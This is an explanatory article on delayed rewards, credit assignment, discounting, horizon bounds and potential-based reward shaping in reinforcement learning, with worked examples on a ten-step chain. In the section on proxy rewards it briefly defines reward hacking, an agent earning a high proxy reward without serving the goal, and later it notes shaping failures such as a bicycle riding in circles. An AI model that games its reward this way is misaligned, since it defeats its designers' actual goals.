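# Delayed reward and per-step reward shaping in reinforcement learning

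## What delayed reward is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher rewards. A delayed reward is one that arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. For example, a baker spends about two days on a sourdough loaf, feeding the starter, mixing, folding, shaping, proving and baking, and finds out how it went on cutting the loaf open. If the crumb is dense, the starter may have been weak, the kitchen cold, or the second fold too rough. The crumb is the result of all the steps together, so it doesn't show the baker which one to change next time.

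A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts single actions, but Barto, one of the field's early researchers, points out that the feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the system has done so far. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result.

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a machine that has won a game of chess should divide the credit among the decisions that led to the win. He thought equal shares would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that a machine built that way could not solve much. As a warning, he cited a program by Friedberg that wrote random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and reinforced the individual instructions after each success. It learned a few trivial tasks, but about a thousand times more slowly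 than blind chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together. Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the case where the decisions follow one another in time. One of the systems he explored controlled a cart on a track with only a failure signal as feedback, and a second component learned from that signal to evaluate the control decisions moment by moment. The problem is still open. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a proposal that borrows from spiking neural networks, calls sparse rewards a "fundamental challenge", particularly in long-horizon control.

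### The vocabulary

The *agent* is the program that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the position on a chessboard. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state.

A *step* is one decision by the agent. For a language model, a step can be a single token (a word or a fragment of one), a line of reasoning, or a whole turn in a conversation. The *horizon* is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end. It depends heavily on what counts as a step, since a task of thirty turns can easily contain thirty thousand tokens.

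The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one attempt. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t onwards is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … , up to the last step.

A reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 when γ = 0.99 and for the full 1 when γ = 1.

Three further quantities describe what the agent can expect. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows a given policy from there. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), describes Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates such numbers from experience. The *advantage* is the difference between the two,

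A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats credit assignment as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from limited experience. It finds no agreement in the literature on how to measure that influence, so it is too simple to equate the advantage with the credit an action deserves. Q-values record a statistical association between actions and outcomes, which makes them comparatively easy to learn and good enough for choosing actions, but brittle when the environment changes. A measure of what the action caused would be more robust to such changes, but is much harder to get from experience alone.

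### A chain of n steps

A small artificial task makes these quantities easy to compute. The agent starts at the beginning of a chain of n steps and chooses between two actions at each step. The wrong action ends the attempt with reward 0. The right action moves the agent one step forward and gives no reward, until the n-th right action, which gives a reward of 1.

Suppose n = 10, there is no discounting, and the policy chooses each action by flipping a fair coin. The value of the first state is 1/1,024, because the agent must choose the right action ten times in a row. After the first right action it needs nine more, so that action has a Q-value of 1/512 and an advantage of 1/1,024. At the tenth step, the state's value is 1/2 and the right action's Q-value is 1, so its advantage is 1/2. Success requires both actions, but the last has an advantage 512 times as large as the first.

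The advantage also depends on the policy. If the agent chose correctly nine times out of ten at every step, the advantage of the first right action would be about 0.039, some forty times what it was under the coin-flipping policy. The same action is worth more because the agent is more likely to choose correctly at the later steps.

### Learning from the return, or from the next prediction

The calculation above relied on knowing the rules of the chain. An agent normally doesn't know them, so it has to estimate values from its own attempts. There are two basic ways to do that.

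*Monte Carlo* learning waits. When the attempt is over, the algorithm moves the estimate for each state it visited towards the return that actually followed:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α (Gₜ − V(sₜ)),

where α, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. *Temporal-difference* learning, or TD learning, makes its correction after a single step, and lets the next prediction stand in for the part of the return that has yet to come:

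V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)).

The quantity in the outer brackets is the *TD error*. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) explains that conventional methods assign credit using the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, while TD methods use the difference between successive predictions. If the dough has barely risen by bedtime, the baker expects a worse loaf than at noon and can suspect a mistake in the afternoon's work before baking anything. Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky discussed at length in 1961, had done something close to this. It compared its direct score for a position with the score it got by searching several moves ahead, so it could learn at each move without finishing the game.

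Suppose all ten estimates on the chain start at zero. After the first success, Monte Carlo learning moves all of them towards 1, but the basic TD rule moves only the last, because the reward and the next prediction were both zero at every earlier step. Under the TD rule, the ninth estimate first moves after the second success, the eighth after the third, and so on back to the start.

One reason to use TD learning instead of Monte Carlo is that its updates are less noisy. A full return reflects every chance event between the state and the end of the attempt, so it varies a lot from one attempt to the next, especially when the end is far off. A TD update looks only one step ahead, so it varies less, but it includes any error in the next prediction. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between lower variance and added bias. They add that in long tasks, limits on computation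 and memory can make it impossible to wait for full returns. Intermediate methods look several steps ahead before relying on a prediction.

Values only say how good things are; something still has to change the behaviour. A *policy gradient* method does so directly. The policy is typically a neural network, and the algorithm shifts the network's parameters in a direction proportional to the average, over the states and actions the agent meets, of

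A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and the ∇ term is the change in the parameters that raises that probability fastest. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change to the parameters.

In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of the advantage, and late feedback can make that estimate less accurate. A common estimate is the return of the attempt minus the predicted value of the state. Suppose the agent on the chain makes four right choices and then a wrong one. The return is 0 and every prediction along the way was above 0, so the algorithm makes all five actions less likely, including the four right ones. Over enough attempts the errors cancel, because right actions also occur in the successes, but this can take a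 very large number of attempts. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms may get stuck when the only reward comes at the end.

### What the feedback is about

*Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final result only, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or a program passes its tests. *Process supervision* is feedback on each intermediate step, as when a teacher marks a proof line by line. Process supervision gives the learning algorithm far more feedback, but it requires a person or model that can judge unfinished work. *Reward shaping* adds rewards on intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster, and it similarly requires somebody to decide what counts as progress.

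A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for the designer's goal, such as the colour of a loaf's crust when the goal is good bread. *Reward hacking* is earning a high proxy reward without serving that goal, for example by painting the loaf brown.

### Sparse is not the same as delayed

A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every step, while a *dense* reward carries some information on most steps. Sparse rewards are very often delayed too, and people use "sparse" and "delayed" interchangeably, but a reward can be both dense and delayed. A shop's takings come in every day, for example, but today's figure may reflect stock that the owner ordered six weeks ago. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish delay from sparsity by how actions influence outcomes. When rewards are delayed, actions may affect outcomes all the time, only late, whereas when rewards are sparse, outcomes hardly vary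 whatever the agent does, apart from a few rare cases.

Papers use "delayed" and "sparse" differently enough to cause confusion. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves "delayed" for rewards that arrive only at the end of an attempt, and uses "sparse" for cases between that and immediate reward. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a single 0 or 1 at the end of a chess game a sparse reward, because it is hard to say what each move is worth. It distinguishes this from a reward that is clearly defined for each step but reaches the agent late. It finds that this kind of delay usually slows learning without affecting the final performance.

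Experimenters can delay reward deliberately. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) used Atari versions of tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man, which normally award points during play, and withheld the score until the game ended. The total reward is unchanged, so the optimisation problem stays the same, at least if later rewards keep their full weight. But the task is harder for the learning algorithm because it gets no information about when the points were scored.

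*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states whose reward exceeds the base reward, and calls a task sparse when that share is far below 1. The n-step chain has 2n transitions, one for each action at each step, and one of them meets this condition, so its density is 1/(2n). *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, and two variations on the chain support this.

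In the first variation, both actions move the agent forward at every step except the last, where only one of them is rewarded. The density is still 1/(2n), but a coin-flipping agent now succeeds half the time however long the chain is, and the reward immediately follows the only choice that matters. In the second variation, the first action determines the outcome and the rest have no effect; Pignatelli and colleagues use a task of this type to explain credit. A coin-flipping agent again succeeds half the time, and the density is almost unchanged. But n − 1 irrelevant actions now separate the decisive choice from its reward, so an algorithm that favours recent actions, as most do, will at first reinforce the wrong ones.

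*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures this distance with the *credit assignment length*, which is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. This length is n at the start of the original chain and 1 at the last step.

The original chain is hard for another reason. Every action in a successful attempt is necessary, so the agent can't credit an idle action by mistake, but with ten steps, an agent that chooses by coin flip succeeds on average only once in 1,024 attempts. Pignatelli and colleagues classify this as a problem of *exploration*, which means finding a success in the first place. Credit assignment begins once there are successes to learn from. Experiments often fail to separate the two problems, and Pignatelli and colleagues consider it an open question how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to converge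 on a good policy.

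## Why learning slows as the reward moves further away

A coin-flipping agent's chance of success on a chain of n steps is 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 at ten steps and about one in a million at twenty. If the value estimates start at zero, none of the algorithms described so far changes anything before the first success, because every return and every prediction is zero.

Errors compound quickly over a long task, even when an agent is skilled at the individual steps. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time completes ten steps in about 35% of attempts and fifty steps in about 0.5%. At 99% per step, it completes fifty steps in about 61% of attempts. A slightly higher success rate at each step can therefore make a long task fairly easy to learn instead of almost impossible.

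*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the number of possible solutions to a control problem often grows exponentially with the horizon. The twenty-step chain has about a million sequences of choices, and only one of them succeeds. But the share that succeeds matters more than the total. If only the last choice counted, half of the sequences would earn the reward. As a remedy, the paper studies training the agent on nearby goals in the hope that it also gets better at reaching distant ones. On the chain, this would work only if what the agent learned about the early steps carried over to the later ones.

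### One return for every action

Once successes do occur, the algorithm has to work out which actions earned them, and a Monte Carlo policy gradient does this crudely. Write zₜ for ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), which is called the *score* of the action at step t. If the only reward is R, at the end, and there is no discounting, the gradient estimate from one attempt is

g = R (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

If rewards arrive along the way, the algorithm can multiply each action's score by only the rewards that came after that action. A single reward at the end comes after every action, so every score gets the same multiplier.

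In any state, the scores average to zero over the actions the policy might choose, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others. This holds whatever happened earlier, so the scores at different steps are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If R were 1 whatever the agent did, there would be nothing to learn and the true gradient would be zero, but g would still vary between attempts. The variance of g would be proportional to n if the scores were about equally variable at each step.

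The size of this noise relative to the signal can be calculated for the task in which only the first action matters. A coin-flipping policy with one parameter per step, the log-odds of choosing one action over the other, has a score of +1/2 or −1/2 at each step. The algorithm subtracts the average return, 1/2, from R, a standard correction called a *baseline*. At the first step, the product of the corrected return and the score is always 1/4 in the direction of the good action. At each of the other steps, the product is +1/4 or −1/4 at random, which averages to zero with a variance of 1/16. The signal therefore has a squared size of 1/16 and the noise has a total variance of (n − 1)/16, so the algorithm has to average n − 1 attempts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Without the baseline, it would need 2n − 1.

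In the original chain, by contrast, g is zero in all but 1/2ⁿ of attempts, so its variance shrinks as the chain gets longer. But the square of the gradient shrinks faster, and without a baseline the variance is 2ⁿ − 1 times that square. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that no universal multiplier based on the horizon alone gives the variance of a policy gradient. The variance depends on how the scores vary together, on the baseline, and on which attempts the policy tends to produce.

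Late rewards also make Monte Carlo value estimates noisy. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a method for spreading a final reward over earlier steps, calculates how many estimates a single uncertain event can affect. If each state can be reached from c others on average, uncertainty in one state affects about c states one step earlier, c² states two steps earlier, and so on. This exponential growth lasts until nearly every state at the earlier steps is affected, after which the total grows only linearly with the delay. The calculation assumes random connections between states. On the chain, each state has only one predecessor, so c = 1 and there is no exponential growth.

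Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tested this in a grid world, a simulated environment of squares, with delays of 5 to 30 steps. The number of state-action pairs whose estimates had a variance above a set threshold rose exponentially with the delay. This count measures how many estimates are noisy, not how long each takes to settle. The variance of the estimates still fell in inverse proportion to the number of visits.

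### Passing the reward back

TD learning avoids much of this noise, but it passes the reward back only one step per success, and the amount shrinks with each step. Suppose an agent on the ten-step chain already makes the right choice every time, so the true value of every state is 1, but its estimates all start at zero. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the first success moves the tenth state's estimate to 0.1, and the second moves the ninth's to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth success, which moves it only to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

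Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that all Q-values start at zero, that the learning rate is fixed below 1, and that no reward arrives before the end of the episode. The first update to a Q-value then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between that state-action pair and the reward. They conclude that TD learning needs exponentially many updates to correct its estimates.

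That conclusion needs care because the theorem covers only the first update, and later updates can be much larger. On the chain, the estimate at the start after m successes equals the probability of getting at least ten heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. This is about 0.02 after 50 successes, 0.55 after 100, and above 0.99 after 200. A twenty-step chain needs about 200 successes to pass one half, so the number of successes grows roughly in proportion to the length. Arjona-Medina and colleagues make their exponential claim for agents whose sequences of states are random, because of chance or exploration. For an agent that always repeats the same sequence, they cite an earlier result that the growth is "superquadratic".

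*Eligibility traces* speed up the process. A trace is a fading record of the states the agent has visited, so one TD error can correct many earlier estimates at once. The correction shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state 100 steps before the reward gets about 0.00001 of the correction. Setting λ to 1 removes most of the fading, but the method then behaves like Monte Carlo learning and is as noisy.

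### Discounting the goal away

Designers can also reduce the noise by lowering the discount factor, γ. In the formula that Arjona-Medina and colleagues use for the variance of a return, each step back multiplies the variance from later steps by γ². With γ = 0.99, randomness 100 steps ahead contributes about 13% of its variance to the present estimate. This is a good trade-off if most of what happens that far ahead has little to do with the current action.

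Discounting is a poor choice when the goal is far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, at the start. An agent that maximises the discounted return would give it up for an immediate reward of 0.0001. Discounting doesn't make the distant reward easier to detect either. When the only reward comes at a fixed final step, discounting shrinks its average and standard deviation by the same factor, so the signal is as hard to distinguish from the noise as before.

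With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps later is worth about 0.37 at the start, but the return also includes more noise from distant steps than it would with a lower γ. The right γ also depends on what counts as a step. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves about 74% of the final reward after thirty turns, but if those turns contain thirty thousand tokens, the same discount applied per token leaves practically nothing.

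### When the outcome hardly depends on an early step

Even if successes are common and nothing is discounted, the final result may depend very little on the early steps. Suppose a task is always either on track or off track, each step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state, and it succeeds if it ends on track. With fifty steps left, it succeeds 50.26% of the time if the first step left it on track and 49.74% of the time if the first step left it off track. About half of all attempts succeed, but it takes tens of thousands of them to detect this difference.

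Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, a preprint that applies operations research to both factories and language models, derives a general bound on this loss of signal. It measures how different two probability distributions are with the χ²-divergence, which is zero when they are identical and larger when they are easier to tell apart. Let Δ² be the divergence between the states that follow a good step t and those that follow a bad one. Each later step preserves at most a share η of the divergence, where η is between 0 and 1. With H steps in total, the divergence between the two distributions of final outcomes is at most

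η^(H−t) Δ².

In the example above, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. It would be 1 if work never switched between on track and off track, and 0 if the next state didn't depend on the current one.

The number of attempts, N, needed to tell a good step from a bad one is inversely proportional to the remaining divergence. If ε is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible mistakes (calling a good step bad and calling a bad step good), then

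N ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²),

as long as the remaining divergence is no greater than 1. Solving for the distance, and ignoring the small correction for ε, gives what Emadi calls the *critical horizon*:

H_crit ≈ ln(NΔ²) / ln(1/η).

Steps further from the end than the critical horizon can't be judged reliably from N outcomes. With 10,000 outcomes and a signal strength Δ² of 0.2, the numerator is ln 2,000, or about 7.6. For η = 0.85, the denominator is about 0.163, so the critical horizon is about 47 steps. For η = 0.90, the horizon is about 72 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only about four steps to the first horizon and seven to the second.

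Emadi applies these figures to a semiconductor production line with 50 stages. With η = 0.85, the line needs at least one checkpoint before the final test, but with η = 0.90, Emadi concludes that the final test is enough. The second conclusion is less secure because the bound gives only a minimum number of outcomes, and a step within the critical horizon might need more. However, Emadi constructs cases where the minimum is enough, up to a constant factor, so the exponential rate can't be improved in general.

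A checkpoint can greatly reduce the number of outcomes needed. With η = 0.85, judging the start of the 50-stage line from the final test takes at least about 17,000 outcomes. If an inspector also checks the work halfway, the signal has to pass through only 25 stages, and the minimum falls to about 290. Emadi finds that evenly spaced checkpoints are best when every stage loses signal at the same rate. But to keep the number of outcomes from growing exponentially, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process.

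#### Why more rollouts add little

An algorithm can run several rollouts from the same state and average their outcomes. This reduces the noise but doesn't strengthen the signal, because each rollout still has to pass through all the remaining steps. The critical horizon grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes, so even many more outcomes extend it by only a few steps.

Emadi adds a second limit, for rollouts whose outcomes are correlated. If W rollouts from one state have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth only

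W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can't exceed 1/ρ however large W is. With ρ = 0.2, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth just under 5. In the example with η = 0.85, multiplying the data by five would extend the critical horizon from about 47 steps to about 57. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 among language model rollouts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The number of effective rollouts levelled off at 2.2, close to the predicted 2.0.

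This cap doesn't apply when the policy is fixed and the algorithm samples each continuation separately, because the outcomes are then independent given the starting state. The average becomes more accurate in proportion to W, as Emadi's own result for independent rollouts shows. Correlation matters more for a question about many problems at once, such as whether a certain kind of step usually helps. Adding rollouts on the same problem then helps much less than adding problems.

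#### What the bound assumes

Emadi assumes that a fixed policy produced all the attempts and that success depends only on the final state. States are summaries of the reasoning's content, such as the claims a solution has established so far, and the next summary may depend only on the current one. Emadi uses summaries because credit assignment concerns the content of the reasoning, and many different texts have the same content. The full text keeps every earlier line, so it would seem to lose no information. For summaries, the bound requires η to be below 1 at every step, which means that good and bad summaries must to some extent lead to the same later ones.

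The chain meets these conditions with two summaries, "still going" and "ended". Its η equals the agent's probability of choosing correctly, so the signal about an early step fades at the same exponential rate as the chance of success. On the chain, the bound therefore mostly describes the same exploration problem. It is more useful in cases like the on-track example, where successes are common but uninformative.

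The evidence that real reasoning behaves this way is still thin. Emadi's main tests of the decay rate and the critical horizon used artificial chains with a known η. In one test with 1,000 samples, the accuracy of judging a step fell to chance at or before the predicted distance. That confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how large η is when a language model solves a problem. Emadi also suggests that the bound explains why value networks trained on final outcomes often predict nearly the same value for all early steps. On this view, the networks are making the best predictions the data allow. That is plausible, but ruling out an ordinary training failure would require measuring η in such a model.

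The bound's theoretical scope is also limited. Emadi cites a 2025 result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision if *concentrability* is bounded. Concentrability measures how much more often another policy might visit a situation than the policy that collected the data. Emadi argues that concentrability grows exponentially with the horizon in long processes where any step can fail, and that the result therefore doesn't apply to them.

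### Whether a long horizon is hard in itself

Theorists have also studied whether a long horizon makes a task hard once other differences are removed. Longer tasks often have more reward to gain or lose, so the comparison should hold the total reward fixed, for example by limiting it to 1 per attempt. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal noted that people regard long horizons as very challenging, while recent theory had found that they affected the amount of data needed only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove, without those assumptions, that the minimum amount of data grows with the horizon.

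The answers since then have mostly gone the other way, at least for tasks with a limited number of states and the same rules at every step. The number of attempts an early algorithm needed grew only with the logarithm of the horizon H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the dependence on H, so for fixed numbers of states and actions and a fixed accuracy, the number of attempts is constant however long each one is. But this constant grew exponentially with the number of states, because the algorithm collected data by trying every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) reduced the growth to a polynomial by changing how the agent explored as data came in.

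The newest result, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, concerns *regret*, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. For S states, A actions and K attempts, they prove that regret grows no faster than

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors in S, A, K and the allowed probability of failure. The first term matches the best possible rate for a *contextual bandit*, a task with a single decision and an immediate reward. So after enough attempts, a task of a million steps is no harder than a task of one step by this measure. The rewards may also arrive all at once, so the result covers delayed rewards. Part of the proof relies on the fact that the best achievable return can only fall as fewer steps remain. Although there are H sets of state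 values to estimate, rounding them leaves a number of different sets that doesn't depend on H.

A coin-flipping agent needs 2ⁿ attempts on average to solve an n-step chain. An agent that remembers what each action did at each step can solve the twenty-step chain in at most 21 attempts, because every failure reveals one wrong action and there are only twenty to find. The coin-flipping agent needs exponentially many attempts because it doesn't use the results of earlier ones.

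The guarantees are very loose. With ten states and two actions, S⁸A³ is 800 million. An agent can fall short by at most 1 per attempt, so the guarantee places no real limit on the shortfall for at least the first 800 million attempts. Choosing actions by coin flip finds the reward of a ten-step chain in about a thousand attempts. The algorithm may do far better in practice than the proof requires. Zhou and colleagues also note that if the rules can change from step to step, some growth with √H is unavoidable in general.

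These results don't contradict Emadi's bound, because the agents learn from different information. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm chooses which actions to try, observes which state follows each one, and is given the reward for every state and action. It can therefore work backwards from the reward to find which early actions lead to it. Emadi's learner has a fixed set of attempts and must evaluate a step by whether those attempts succeeded.

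A language model can't keep a table of what each action did in each state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token openings, and most of them will never appear in training. The model has to generalise from the texts it was trained on to new ones, and the horizon-free guarantees don't cover that.

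## Step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Reward shaping can teach an agent to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a way to add step rewards without changing which policies are best.

The method starts with a *potential*, Φ, which is a number for each state that expresses how promising the designer thinks the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus the discounted change in potential,

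F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is then optimal with the added rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of online course notes, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

### The proof

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, … , sₙ. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

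(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so the shaping rewards shift the return of every attempt from that state by the same amount and don't change the ranking of policies.

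The same cancellation works from any later state to the end. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, gives the result for an arbitrary policy. If V′ and Q′ are the values with shaping, then

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the true advantage of every action is also unchanged. Shaping can help only by improving the estimates the algorithm uses while it learns.

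Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but none is safe in every task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that potential-based shaping remains the only safe reward to add even if the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from one state to the next.

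### Step rewards on the chain

On the ten-step chain with γ = 1, let Φ be k/10 after k right steps and zero at every end state. Each of the first nine right steps then gives a reward of 0.1. The tenth ends the attempt, so it gives the original reward of 1 minus the accumulated 0.9, which is also 0.1. A wrong step subtracts everything accumulated so far, so an agent that makes seven right choices and then a wrong one gains 0.7 and then loses 0.7. A failed attempt still returns 0 in total and a successful one still returns 1, but the agent now gets feedback at almost every step.

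A plain bonus of 0.1 per right step looks similar, except that the agent keeps its bonuses when an attempt fails. This is harmless on the original chain, because the right action is still the best one everywhere. But suppose the last step succeeds only 30% of the time even with the right action, and the first state also offers a shortcut that ends the task at once and succeeds 40% of the time. The shortcut is the better choice, but with the plain bonus it is worth only 0.4 on average, while the long route is worth 1.3 (1.0 in bonuses and 0.3 from the task). With the potential, the long route is worth 0.3 and the shortcut 0.4, which are their average rewards from the task alone.

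A plain bonus is even worse if the agent can undo its progress and make it again, because it collects the bonus each time. With γ = 1, the potential-based rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, to rewards without this property.

### The ideal potential and what it requires

The best potential in principle is V*, the value function of the optimal policy. The shaped reward for an action then averages

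r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

On the chain, V* is 1 in every state before the end, because the optimal policy always succeeds from there. Every right step gets a shaped reward of 0, including the last one, where the reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. A wrong step gets −1 immediately, wherever it occurs, so a learner that considers only the next reward can solve this task.

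But V* is what the agent was supposed to learn. Anyone who knew V* and where each action leads could choose the action with the highest r + γV*(s′). On the chain, V* is easy to guess because any mistake ends the attempt and the goal can still be reached from every other state. In the variation where only the first action matters, V* is 1 after the good action and 0 after the bad one, so writing down the potential requires knowing which action is good. In chess, it would require knowing the result of every position under perfect play.

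Designers therefore use rough estimates of V*. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. They ran one test on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Klassen explains that the agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half of that estimate. In another grid, the agent had to pick up flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had.

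In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) get the potential by solving a simplified version of the task. Describing a simpler task is often easier for a person than writing a potential directly. For a maze of eight rooms, the simplified version has only the rooms and their connections, and each room's value becomes the potential of every square in it. Q-learning with this potential did better than an earlier method that has to train two agents.

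If Φ is fairly close to V*, the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead, but Φ must be nearly perfect before the agent can choose well without looking ahead at all. Suppose there is no discounting, actions have predictable results, and Φ is always within ε of V*. An agent that always takes the action with the highest shaped reward can lose up to 2ε at each step, by overrating the action it takes by ε and underrating a better one by ε. With ε = 0.01, it can lose 1 over fifty steps, which is the whole reward if success is worth 1. If the agent plans ten steps at a time, it can make this error only once every ten steps, so it loses at most 0.1 over the same fifty steps.

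### What a potential does to learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount. This is because the second agent's higher initial Q-values add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its TD error, the same amount that the shaping reward adds to the first agent's.

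In any state s, the two agents' Q-values differ by Φ(s) for every action. If the agents choose actions by comparing Q-values, as most methods do, they behave identically. For an agent with a table of Q-values, a potential is an initial guess that the agent later corrects from experience.

That guess can greatly speed up learning on the ten-step chain. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the higher Q-value and flips a coin when there is a tie. Without shaping, and with all Q-values starting at zero, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find its first success and about another 1,000 to pass the reward back to the start. With Φ = V*, the agent learns as if every Q-value started at 1. Trying a wrong action lowers its Q-value, while the right action's stays at 1, so the agent makes at most one mistake at each step and about five in total. With Φ = k/10, it makes 5.5 mistakes on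 average, because a mistake at the first step takes back no shaping reward and the agent may repeat it. Both potentials work so well because every mistake on the chain is immediately detectable. A rough potential would help less in a maze, where a wrong turn may look like progress for a long time.

#### The cost of a bad potential

A bad potential can slow learning just as much. Wiewiora warns that reaching a goal for the first time can take exponentially long if the initial Q-values are below their optimal values. If they are above their optimal values and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

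Suppose the designer of the chain sets Φ to −1 in every state before the end. Any mistake now moves the agent from a state where Φ is −1 to one where it is 0, which gives a reward of 1. Success gives a total reward of 2, still exactly 1 more than failure, as the theorem guarantees. But the agent described above will never get past the step where it makes its first mistake, unless it sometimes acts at random.

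Even the ideal potential can fail if the initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent quickly learned the way to the goal. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. The first update raises a Q-value only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value. When Q₀ is 1, the first update lowers the Q-value of even the best action, so the agent has to try all the alternatives, possibly many times. When Q₀ is −1, the update can raise the Q-value of a poor action, and the agent may stick with it.

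The initial Q-values of a neural network are difficult to control, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states adds b to every reward except the last. They choose b to offset both the initial Q-value and any constant reward per step. They tested three initial Q-values in grid experiments with a reward only at the goal. With 250,000 training steps, the agent found the best policy only when b had the value that offset the initial Q-value.

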